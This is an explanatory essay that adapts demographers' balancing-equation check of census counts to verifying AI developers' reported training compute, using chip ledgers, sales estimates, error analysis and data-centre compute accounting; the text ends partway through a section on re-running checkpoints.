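# Checking reported AI training compute with the demographers' balancing equation

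## How a census is checked, and what training compute is

Demographers use a method called demographic analysis to check a census. They add up a country's births over several decades, subtract the deaths, add the people who moved in and subtract the people who moved out. This gives a second estimate of the population from records largely independent of the census. A gap between the estimate and the count is evidence of error in one or the other. The US Census Bureau has run this check on every decennial census since 1960.

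Outsiders also struggle to confirm the training compute that AI developers report. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers use it to compare models, and under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. Often only the developer knows the figure directly, but others hold related records, including chip shipments, cloud providers' logs, power use and company accounts, which might together give a second estimate. Existing proposals for compute accounting would do part of this by comparing all the computing available with all declared uses, which would reveal any large undeclared use. Applying the demographers' method to chips relies on an analogy, which depends on details of the census check.

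### The balancing equation

Demographers at Princeton University devised the method to estimate the errors of the 1950 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Independent Census Bureau Population Estimates Will Help Assess Accuracy*. The data have improved since then, but the identity underneath has stayed the same:

population = births − deaths + immigration − emigration

This is one case of a general balancing equation, in which a stock equals its earlier level plus additions minus removals. The same equation applies to money in an account. Because it is true by definition, a wrong total can only come from wrong entries.

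The Bureau fills in the entries one birth cohort (everyone born in the same year) at a time. At a news conference in December 2020, its officials described the procedure as a pair of questions (U.S. Census Bureau, 2020). The first is who appears in the birth records but was not living in the United States on census day, 1 April 2020. These are people who had died or moved abroad. The second is who was living there but does not appear in the birth records. These are immigrants, people who had come from Puerto Rico, and people born abroad to American parents.

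The worked example follows the 2.1 million boys born in 1990–91. By 2020, about 68,000 had died and international migration had added a net 355,000 males to the cohort. The 2020 census should therefore have counted about 2.4 million men aged 29. The Bureau repeats the calculation for both sexes and for every cohort back to 1945, then adds the results.

Births and deaths come from the vital records of the National Center for Health Statistics. Migration is harder to count because a person can cross a border many times. In earlier decades the Bureau tried to tally arrivals and departures separately. For 2020 that would have meant reconstructing 75 years of movement, so the staff instead took the number of foreign-born residents in the 2019 American Community Survey, a large household survey, and projected it forward to census day. That figure already reflects past immigration, emigration and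 deaths among the foreign-born. So although the equation is written in terms of flows, the largest part of its migration term comes from a stock, the number of foreign-born people living in the country at one time. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2024) lists some smaller inputs, including Defense Department records of armed forces overseas and other countries' censuses and surveys.

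Birth records from before 1945 have too many gaps for this treatment. For people aged 75 and over, the Bureau therefore uses enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and adjusts for people who never enrol or enrol late. The size of that adjustment is partly guesswork. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert panel's review, explains that for its low estimate the Bureau uses unadjusted enrolment, for its middle estimate it assumes that 1.7% of the age group is missing, and for its high estimate it raises the middle figure by an arbitrary 5%.

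The Bureau produces low, middle and high series because several entries are uncertain in this way. The table combines the panel's figures for each component with the breakdown of the range in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Demographic Analysis Online News Conference* (2020). The figure for deaths is the amount that makes the published totals balance.

| Term | Main record | Low to high series (millions) | Share of the low–high range |
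|---|---|---|---|
| Births since 1945 | Birth certificates | 288.4 to 289.4 | 19.7%, with deaths |
| Deaths | Death certificates | about 22 in every series | included above |
| Net international migration | American Community Survey | 43.2 to 45.6 | 49.7% |
| People aged 75 and over | Medicare enrolment | 21.5 to 23.0 | 30.6% |

Migration accounts for only about 13% of the total but half of the uncertainty. Births account for most of the total, and varying them changes it by about a million people out of 330 million.

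### Net coverage error in 2020

To compare the two figures, demographers compute the net coverage error, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *National Demographic Analysis Tables* (2020) define as a percentage of the demographic estimate:

net coverage error = 100 × (census count − demographic estimate) / demographic estimate

A negative result means that the census counted too few people. The 2020 census counted 331.4 million, and the middle series was 332.6 million. The difference is −1.2 million, and dividing by 332.6 million gives about −0.36%, or −0.35% from the unrounded figures. The other two series give different answers, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* reported:

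| Series | Demographic estimate (millions) | Count minus estimate (millions) | Net coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 330.7 | +0.7 | +0.22% |
| Middle | 332.6 | −1.2 | −0.35% |
| High | 335.5 | −4.1 | −1.21% |

So the check could not show whether the census had counted too many people or too few. It did limit the plausible error to not much more than 1% in either direction, under the Bureau's own range of assumptions. This was consistent with a second check, the Post-Enumeration Survey, which re-interviews a sample of households and matches their answers to census forms. The survey's estimate of the error was −0.24%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points.

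The Bureau treats the demographic estimate as the benchmark by convention, but when the estimate and the census count disagree, either could be wrong. In 2000, the first version of the estimate was wrong because it included too little immigration. The net error can also be small even when the census misses many people, because people counted twice can cancel out those missed.

### When the check is informative

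The equation worked very well for some groups and badly for others in the same year. These differences show what the method needs to work well.

This check needs nearly complete records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Data Quality Results* (2022) gives errors of −5.3%, −5.4% and −5.5% for children under five in its three series. The series agree closely because almost every birth leaves a certificate and small children have had little time to migrate. Whichever series is used, the census missed about one young child in twenty. A similar finding after the 2010 census had already led the Bureau to change its form and its training of census takers. For the oldest people, the Bureau uses Medicare records instead of birth certificates, and the high series differs from the middle one by about five percentage points on average. The low and middle series show the census overcounting this group,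 while the high series shows undercounts about as often as overcounts. For this group, the comparison therefore mostly tests the Medicare adjustment.

The records must also come from somewhere other than the census. The Bureau published its 2020 estimates in December 2020, four months before the first census results, so that nobody could suspect the staff of steering one figure toward the other. Separate origins matter even more than separate dates. The Post-Enumeration Survey has a known weakness here, since the people who avoid a census taker tend to avoid a survey interviewer as well, and the survey then misses the same people the census missed. A birth certificate does not depend on anyone opening the door. (The Bureau in fact uses sex ratios from demographic analysis to correct the survey for this.)

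The National Academies panel calls the demographic estimates only "largely independent" of the census. The American Community Survey is probably one remaining link. Vink (2026) explains in *Quality of the Population Estimates in Danger After 2030* that the Bureau's annual population estimates start from the last census and serve as controls for surveys. An error in one census could therefore slightly affect the data used to check the next.

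The census and the demographic estimate must define a person, and each category of person, in the same way. Race is usually the problem, because census forms let people choose "some other race", an answer that the older birth and death records lack. Demographers have to reassign those people before comparing the two. Citro (2021), in *Preliminary Assessment of Aspects of Census Quality via Demographic Analysis*, simulated this step for people who gave Black as their only race. The census had counted 41.1 million, against a middle demographic estimate of 45.5 million, an apparent undercount of nearly 10%. Reassignment raised the count to 43.2 million and cut the apparent undercount to 5.2%. On these figures, almost half of the original gap came from a difference in categories, which better counting would not have fixed. The exact split is uncertain because Citro deliberately used a simple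 adjustment based on 2010 patterns.

Definitions can distort the estimate itself even more. For Hispanic children under five, the low and high series imply coverage errors 14 percentage points apart. The National Academies panel traces much of this gap to the rule for assigning a baby's ethnicity. The low series uses the mother's ethnicity, while the high series counts the baby as Hispanic if either parent is.

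The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September 2026, would set new criteria for a person's "usual residence". It would leave non-citizens without a green card out of the count that allots seats in Congress, according to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026). It would also count people where they spent most of their time between 3 January and 1 April, so a New Yorker who spends the winter elsewhere would be counted there. Vink, a demographer at Cornell, argues that such a census might no longer serve as a base for the annual estimates, which depend on where people live over a whole year. Demographic analysis would face a related problem, because its estimate, built from births, deaths and migration, covers everyone living in the country. If the rule left some of them out of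 the census, the gap between the two figures would include those exclusions as well as counting errors.

Last, the people who keep the records should have little reason to falsify them. Parents and hospitals register a birth because the child will need the certificate. The government does not use the demographic estimate to allot seats or funds, so that gives them no reason to falsify the records. People may, however, have a reason to avoid answering the census itself. Vink expects a question about legal status to deter many households, and asks why anyone would answer if the answer removes them from the count. At the 2020 news conference, a reporter raised a similar worry about distrust among Latino families. Eric Jensen, the Bureau's senior expert on demographic analysis, replied that trouble in collecting census answers would not affect the estimates, because the administrative records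 already existed. The check is most useful when people's motives could distort only one side of the comparison.

### Training compute

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets those values. A cluster of chips runs examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, and people often confuse the two similar abbreviations.

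Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A chatbot does inference each time it answers a question. The same chips can do training in the morning and inference in the afternoon, and the two look the same from outside the building. It is also unclear where training begins and ends. A developer usually makes many trial runs and experiments before the final training run, which produces the released model, and further rounds of adjustment may follow. A figure for training compute therefore means little without a rule about which activities count, much as a population figure depends on a rule about where each person is counted as living.

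The natural unit on the hardware side is the chip-hour, one AI chip in service for one hour. To turn chip-hours into operations, an analyst needs the chip's peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes, and its utilisation, the share of that peak that the job really achieves. Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and large clusters lose more time to breakdowns. For large training runs, published figures have often fallen between about 30% and 50%. The whole conversion is a single multiplication:

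operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10^18, operations in an hour. A developer that runs 10,000 of them for 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours, so the training compute is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

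Now suppose the true utilisation was 30%. The run then performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, and an outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates exactly, but assumed 40%, would overstate the total by a third. In the 2020 census, the largest of the three national errors was 1.2%. A check on training compute that is far less accurate than this will not detect small discrepancies, but it can still be useful because a developer who wanted to hide a large run might understate its compute severalfold.

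A census and a demographic estimate both give the number of people present on one day, so demographers can subtract one from the other directly. A balancing equation for chips would also give a number for one date, either of all chips that exist or of those a company holds. But training compute accumulates over the length of a run, and only on the chips assigned to it. Calculating it from a chip count requires records of how long the chips ran, for whom, what they were doing and how fast. Each of these records can be incomplete or false.

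Which AI records, then, could play the part of births, deaths and migration, and which would be the census?

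## The case for checking reports against a count of chips

In a ledger of AI chips, shipments of new chips correspond to births, retirements to deaths, and sales, rentals and moves between companies to migration. The developer's report takes the place of the census count. The case for having outsiders keep such a ledger rests on the claim that they can count AI chips fairly well, even though they cannot easily learn what the holders do with them.

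### Why outsiders can count chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made an early proposal of this kind. Its wider aim was to let governments confirm that nobody was breaking agreed rules on large training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each developer's chips, which would store records of their own activity. The sample is fair only if the inspectors know about every chip, so Shavit proposed a directory of who owns each one.

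The directory would begin at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer, the class that developers use for efficient training. Inspectors could count the chips there, perhaps with continuous video of key machines, as in nuclear fuel oversight. The silicon then goes to a larger number of plants for cutting and packaging, so Shavit would hold each handler responsible for anything that went missing in its care. When a finished chip reached its owner, the directory would link the chip's unique number to the owner's name. Later entries would cover resale and damage.

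AI chips suit this kind of registration because most go to data-centre operators, which are well placed to track them and report transfers. The chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so individuals buy only a small number, which Shavit would exempt. The industry is still concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of total capacity in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

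Shavit's directory would need an international consortium of governments, whereas financial records already exist. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are publicly traded and must report their revenue every quarter, and a sale of several billion dollars' worth of chips is large enough to show up in their accounts. Such records are useful for much the same reason that birth certificates are useful to demographers. Accountants prepare the revenue figures for investors and tax authorities, and have no particular reason to adjust them to match what an AI developer says about its training.

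Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, uses these traces to estimate how many chips exist. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and the other large designers from 2024. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch expresses its totals in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, using 8-bit arithmetic for both, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. During 2026 Epoch also published estimates of who owns the chips, who uses them and which countries they go to. The country estimates draw on customs records, the field's closest equivalent to migration records.

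Epoch publishes these figures as estimates. Its stated purpose is to understand AI progress and its effects on society, and it does not claim to audit anyone. The rest of the argument depends on how large the errors are when someone uses its data to check a developer's report.

### Two equations

For chips, the balancing equation reads:

stock now = earlier stock + shipments − retirements + transfers in − transfers out

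Transfers cancel out for the world as a whole, because every chip that leaves one holder arrives at another, so a world ledger needs only shipments and retirements. For a single developer, transfers can be the largest entries. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. A ledger for such a developer has to count the chips it can use, whoever owns them, and each rental has to be recorded as a transfer out of the cloud company's stock as well as into the developer's, or the same chips will be counted twice.

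Epoch AI made a mistake of this kind in its ownership data. Until April 2026, it did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which raised the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The correction brought the ownership total into line with the sales total. Keeping separate records of ownership and sales is useful because both cover the same chips, so their totals should agree.

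Because training compute builds up over time, the check also needs chip-hours. Demographers have a similar unit, the person-year, which is one person living for one year or two people living for six months each. They use it when they calculate death rates, because a population that grows during the year has lived fewer person-years than its size in December would suggest. The chip-hour works the same way. It leads to an equation that a census does not need:

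chip-hours available = final training runs + experiments + inference + other work + idle time

Idle time here means hours when a chip is in service but has no job. A chip that runs a job slowly counts as having low utilisation, not as idle.

The chip stock is growing so fast that multiplying a year-end count by the hours in a year greatly overstates the year's chip-hours. Epoch estimates that the world stock, in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025 to about 20 million. If it grew at a steady rate, the average over the year was about 12 million, and an analyst who used the December stock would overstate the chip-hours by about 65%. The same shortcut would produce an error well under 1% for the US population.

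The chip-hour equation also shows that final training runs can be a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 computing at roughly half research and training and half inference, and adds that in 2024 most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even a perfect count of chip-hours would therefore mostly measure experiments and inference.

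### A worked example

Suppose an outsider wants to check a hypothetical developer over one 90-day quarter, using only H100s. Each entry has a standard error, the typical size of the mistake in it.

| Entry | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stock | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Shipments | +12,000 | 1,200 |
| Retirements | −1,000 | 500 |
| Transfers in | +3,000 | 600 |
| Transfers out | −4,000 | 800 |
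| Stock now | 50,000 | 2,600 |

When entries are added or subtracted and their errors are unrelated, the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

error of total = √(error₁² + error₂² + error₃² + …)

The individual errors add up to 5,100, but the combined error is only about 2,600 because some entries will be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Subtracting retirements makes the total smaller but more uncertain, because the retirements figure has its own error.

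If the changes happened evenly through the quarter, the developer had 45,000 chips on average. Over 2,160 hours, that gives 97.2 million chip-hours, with a standard error of about 4.7 million. The developer then declares how it used those chip-hours.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Standard error (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 97.2 | 4.7 |
| Final training run | 30 | 0.6 |
| Experiments | 20 | 2.0 |
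| Inference | 28 | 2.8 |
| Other work | 2 | 0.4 |
| Idle time | 9 | 1.8 |
| Residual | 8.2 | 6.1 |

The residual is the estimated capacity minus the declared uses, including idle time. Here it is 8.2 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation is enough for 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is slightly more than the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, so the residual looks large enough to hide the training of a model that exceeds the threshold.

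The error column does not support that conclusion. The range within two standard errors of the residual runs from about −4 million to +20 million chip-hours, so the true figure could easily be zero. The capacity estimate was accurate to about 5%, but the residual is uncertain by about 75% of its value because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Overcounting the chips by 9% would alone produce the whole residual.

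An exact count of chips would reduce the standard error of the residual from 6.1 million to about 4 million. The residual would then be just over twice its standard error, which by the usual convention would make it worth investigating. But most of the remaining error would come from inference and experiments, which shipment records cannot measure.

A negative residual would mean that the developer declared more work than its known chips could have done, so either the ledger omits some chips or the declaration is too high. A positive residual has at least three possible explanations: undeclared work, chips miscounted in the ledger, or more idle time than the developer reported.

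Real chip data contain similar discrepancies. Epoch AI infers from production and sales figures published by Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, that the company made about 25,000 units in 2024 but sold about 38,900. Epoch attributes the difference of 13,900 to small, cheap chips for use outside data centres, and the company's revenue is consistent with that. But sales from older inventory could also account for some of it. The equation gives only the size of a gap, so finding the cause requires other evidence.

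### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's quarterly accounts do not say how many chips it sold. Epoch estimates the number by dividing revenue by price, which takes several steps.

Epoch starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which Nvidia splits into "compute" and "networking". Epoch excludes networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was compute. Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services, so Epoch subtracts between 1% and 5%.

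Next it divides the revenue among chip models, using Nvidia executives' remarks in earnings announcements. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, revenue from Blackwell, then the newest generation, was about $11 billion. The next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Most of the rest came from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and the later H200.

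Prices are the weakest input, since Nvidia negotiates with each large buyer. Epoch sets a range from press reports, analysts' figures and Nvidia's statements. The range is $25,000 to $32,000 for Hopper chips sold in 2024 and $33,000 to $42,000 for Blackwell chips in their most common configuration. Epoch widens its ranges partly because some customers buy whole servers, whose price includes parts that are not AI chips.

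At about $37,000 each, $11 billion corresponds to roughly 300,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia's quarter ran from November to January, so two of its three months fall in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Two-thirds of 300,000 is 200,000, which is close to Epoch's published median of 201,198 for that calendar quarter.

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave cumulative figures that can be used to test the method. Both sides of the comparison run to October 2025 and leave out sales to China.

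| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate (millions) | Nvidia's figure (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 | 4 | +7.5% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 | 3 | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 | 7 | −2% |

The total is close because an overcount of Hopper chips offsets an undercount of Blackwell chips, as duplicates can offset omissions in a census. A Blackwell chip has roughly 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so missing one changes the compute estimate more than wrongly adding a Hopper chip. Measured in H100-equivalents, the estimate was about 7% too low.

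Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwell "GPUs", but he was counting pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch halved the figure before comparing it with its own estimate, because "GPU" usually means the whole package. Without that adjustment, the estimate would have seemed less than half the true number.

The test is less independent than it appears. Huang also said that the Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, which implies $25,000 each. Epoch's allocation gave Hopper about $126 billion, which at that price would have implied 5 million chips. Epoch took Huang's number of chips into account when it raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025, which partly explains the close match for Hopper. Both the revenue and the disclosed totals also came from Nvidia. This matters little for checking an AI developer, because Nvidia's accounts are still independent of the developer's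 report, but a mistake by Nvidia would affect both columns. Epoch has separate evidence for part of the Hopper total. A US export rule of January 2026 limits H200 sales to China to half of cumulative US sales, and Bloomberg reported that up to a million H200s could go to China, which suggests that Nvidia had sold about 2 million in the United States.

Errors in price also cancel out less than those in the worked example. Epoch's four quarterly estimates of Hopper sales in 2024 add up to 2.67 million chips, and each has a 90% interval from about 15% below the estimate to 18% above it. If the four errors were unrelated, the uncertainty of the annual total would be about 8%. But if Epoch has the price wrong in one quarter, it probably has it wrong in the same direction in the others. If the errors are fully shared, the annual total is as uncertain as each quarter, at about 16%.

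Nvidia is also the easiest case. For the other designers Epoch relies on less direct evidence.

| Designer | Basis of the estimate | Example of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom, divided by a modelled price | Outside estimates of the TPU v7's price run from $8,000 to $13,000 |
| AMD | An estimated share of data-centre revenue | AI chips made up 25% to 40% of that revenue in spring 2025 |
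| Huawei | Published figures from analysts and officials | Estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to about 805,000 chips |
| Amazon | A company statement | Epoch's first estimate was 1.8 times the company's figure |

A chip count that depends on company accounts is much weaker for companies that design their own chips, which include some of the largest holders. Amazon is the clearest example. It mostly uses its Trainium2 chip in its own data centres, so there were no sales figures from which to calculate a total. Epoch AI instead used satellite images and statements about two large sites, estimated what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held, and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. In a January 2026 note in its data, Epoch said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million. The following week Amazon announced 1.4 million, and Epoch corrected its figure in March.

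Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch's dataset extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. By comparison, the low and high series for the 2020 US population differed by about 1.5% of the total. Because Epoch's estimates are so much rougher, an outsider can use them to find only large errors in a developer's report.

### How many chips are in service

Epoch's sales figures count the chips that have left their sellers. To get the number in use, an analyst must subtract the chips that have worn out and those not yet installed.

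Retired chips correspond to deaths in the balancing equation, and Epoch does not model them. It gives a likely lifespan of three to six years and says the exact figure is disputed. At present the omission makes little difference. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about 0.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023. If all of those chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, the stock of 20 million would be only 8% smaller. If only the 2022 chips had stopped working, it would be 1% to 2% smaller.

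The reason is growth. If sales multiply by a factor g each year and chips last L years, then the chips retiring in a given year are a fraction of the chips sold in it:

retirements / shipments = 1 / g^L

With sales growing 2.5 times a year and chips lasting four years, the number of chips retired each year is 1/39 of the number bought, or about 2.6%. If growth slowed to 1.3 times a year, the fraction would rise to 35%, and the uncertain lifespan would become one of the main sources of error. An industry with constant sales would retire as many chips as it bought.

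For one developer, retirements could matter sooner. A company could report working chips as scrapped, which would reduce its apparent capacity and let it use them for undeclared work. Parents have little opportunity to falsely register a child's death in the same way. Shavit proposes investigating whenever one owner reports that many chips have been lost or destroyed.

Installation delay has a much larger effect on the world total today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, only those sold by the end of September were operating at that date, about 16 million, or a fifth fewer. If they take six months, the figure falls to 12 million, or two-fifths fewer. In the United States, three months of births add only about 0.3% to the population,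 so the exact date of registration matters little to demographers.

There is little evidence on the true delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". Nvidia may also record a sale when a server manufacturer takes delivery, before the chips reach any data centre, which would lengthen the gap between revenue and use. Chips can also ship before their revenue is recorded. In 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI noted that no Rubin revenue had been recorded as of the quarter ending in July, so an estimate based on revenue would miss those chips for a while.

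More recent data suggest that the stock has roughly doubled since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Applying that rate to the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025 adds about 19 million by the end of September 2026, for a total near 39 million. This is an extrapolation, but one large component fits it. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of what the trend predicts for all designers combined.

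Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, used Epoch's data to describe more than 60 very large data centres that together represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed capacity. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million, whereas the extrapolation gives only about 31 million sold by the end of June, and fewer installed. Some of the sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may include undelivered chips, and 44 million is probably too high for chips in operation.

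### A ceiling on what a developer could have done

Even an accurate ledger for one developer would give only the most computing the developer could have done, which limits what the comparison can prove.

In the worked example, 97.2 million chip-hours at full speed would perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations. No H100 can exceed its peak speed, so a developer that claimed to have used 4 × 10^26 operations that quarter would be wrong unless the ledger had missed some of its chips. A claim of 2 × 10^26 would be hard to believe, because that many operations would require 57% utilisation from every chip for the entire quarter, with no idle time and no other work, and large runs have usually achieved 30% to 50%.

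Suppose instead that the final training run took 30 million chip-hours, or about 4.3 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, but the developer reports only 2 × 10^25. This is well below the ceiling, as any smaller number would be. Comparing a report with the ceiling can expose one that is too high but cannot, by itself, expose one that is too low. A demographic estimate does not have this limitation because it estimates the same quantity that the census counts, so a large gap in either direction is evidence of error.

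The objection is serious because regulators are mainly concerned about reports that are too low. A developer near a legal threshold has a reason to understate its training compute, while a reason to overstate it is more likely to come from competition for investors or customers. A chip count on its own is therefore better suited to checking for overstated compute than to enforcing a threshold.

A defender of the ledger can reply that a limit on total computing also limits undeclared computing, and that each confirmed use lowers the amount that could be undeclared. If the outsider in the example accepts nothing the developer says, a hidden run could have used up to 97.2 million chip-hours. If independent evidence confirms the 30 million for the declared run and the 28 million for inference, at most 39.2 million are left, enough for 5.6 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. If it also confirms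 the experiments, the other work and the idle time, only the residual of 8.2 million is left. The developer can still understate a run, but the missing chip-hours must appear under some other heading, where somebody might check them.

Shavit also recognised that chips outside the system would limit this reply. By 2023 buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the scheme required, and governments might be unable to find some of them. Developers might also train on ordinary chips, though less efficiently. The system could therefore reliably detect only training runs above a certain size, because smaller ones could take place entirely on untracked chips. Shavit hoped that the most advanced models would need so many chips that their developers would have to use tracked ones. Smuggling and unreported resale of later chips raise the minimum detectable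 size further.

The smallest run that a ledger can be used to detect depends on whose chips it covers. A run of 10^25 operations over 90 days needs about 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation. That is 7% of the average stock in the worked example, so a good ledger for that company might be enough to detect it. But it is only 0.02% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been operating worldwide at the end of 2025. About a million H100-equivalents were double-counted in the case of Oracle's chips, and that many could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in the same 90 days, three hundred times the EU threshold. A world total therefore can't be used to find a run near that threshold, although it could limit claims about runs hundreds of times larger.

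This gets worse as the world stock grows. The EU threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the stock tripled in 2025. If a ledger's percentage error stays the same, the number of operations that fit within the error triples too. If the stock kept tripling every year, the people who maintain the ledger would have to cut its percentage error by two-thirds each year to keep detecting a run of a given size.

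Outsiders would therefore need a ledger for each developer, and confirmation of how the developer used most of its chip-hours, for the ceiling to be informative. Shipment data and company accounts can supply much of the ledger, but evidence of how the chip-hours were used has to come from inside the data centres.

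## The case for accounting for every chip-hour inside data centres

A data-centre operator already has much of the information that an outside count lacks. Its scheduling software assigns each job to particular chips and logs when the job starts and stops, and the industry usually bills by the chip-hour. Supporters of inside accounting want a verifier to collect these records, test them, and match every chip-hour to a known use.

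Accounting for chip-hours inside data centres could make the check much more precise. For the hypothetical developer with an average of 45,000 H100s, the outside ledger left a residual of 8.2 million chip-hours with a standard error of 6.1 million. If inspectors counted the chips on site, fixing the available chip-hours to within 0.5%, and reliable logs measured each use to within 1%, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 million. A residual of 8.2 million would then be twelve times its standard error, and even an undeclared use of 1.3 million chip-hours would be detectable. At 40% utilisation, 1.3 million chip-hours is about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

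These figures assume that the developer under suspicion keeps its logs honestly, so much of the work on this approach is about how to test the logs.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) makes a separate argument that does not depend on precision. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* argues that nearly every limit on AI work requires a full account of the computing. A company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule, even one that does not mention computing, such as a compulsory wait before staff may use a new model. A verifier therefore needs to know how many chips the company has and what all of them are doing.

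### Comparing sources with uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for this comparison of available computing with declared uses. Earlier writers used it more narrowly, for an estimate of the computing that one customer's work consumed on a particular cluster. Similarly, a water company can read one household's consumption from a single meter, but to find leaks it has to subtract the total of all the meters from the water it pumped into the network.

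Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that an inspector could easily miss them.

Ideally the declared uses would add up to all the computing. In practice, the verifier can accept a gap that is smaller than the smallest run worth catching:

largest acceptable gap (as a share) = smallest run worth catching / total computing available

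The paper covers activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. A 90-day run of 10^25 operations is at the low end of that range. It would take 7% of the capacity of the developer with 45,000 chips, so a verifier would have to explain at least 93% of that developer's chip-hours. The same run would take only 0.64% of the capacity of a developer with 500,000 chips, so the verifier would have to explain more than 99%. Baker and colleagues say it may be more practical to watch only for much larger activities, involving hundreds of thousands of chips.

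They divide the verifier's task into parts, which have rough counterparts in a census:

| What the verifier must establish | Counterpart in a census | Help from a balancing equation |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses took place as described | The answers on each form are true | Little, because the declared amounts are entries in the sum |
| Known data centres have no undeclared uses | The forms include everyone at each known address | Direct: chip-hours available minus declared uses |
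| No hidden data centres exist | The address list is complete | Partial: chips sold minus chips found in known data centres |

The verifier must also determine whether an accurately declared use obeys the rules. To check a limit on training compute, the verifier only has to compare the declared total with the limit. Checking other rules, such as a ban on training with certain biological data, would require tests of the model or its data.

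The balance is most useful for known data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a system in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips do and the verifier confirms the entries. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run. For hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

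A verifier can't make up for a weak check in one place with a strong check elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a developer who wants to hide a violation will commit it where discovery is least likely. If the three checks in the table would catch a violation with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30%, the whole system has about a 30% chance of catching that developer. Small violations of different kinds could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for each check than for the total, perhaps half as high.

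### Re-running a sample of the declared work

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters, known as checkpoints. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the developer would declare its checkpoints, code and data. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and checks whether the result approximately matches the later one. For inference, the verifier regenerates a random sample of the model's answers.

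If a fraction q of the declared intervals is false, and a false interval always fails the test, the chance that a sample of n intervals includes at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

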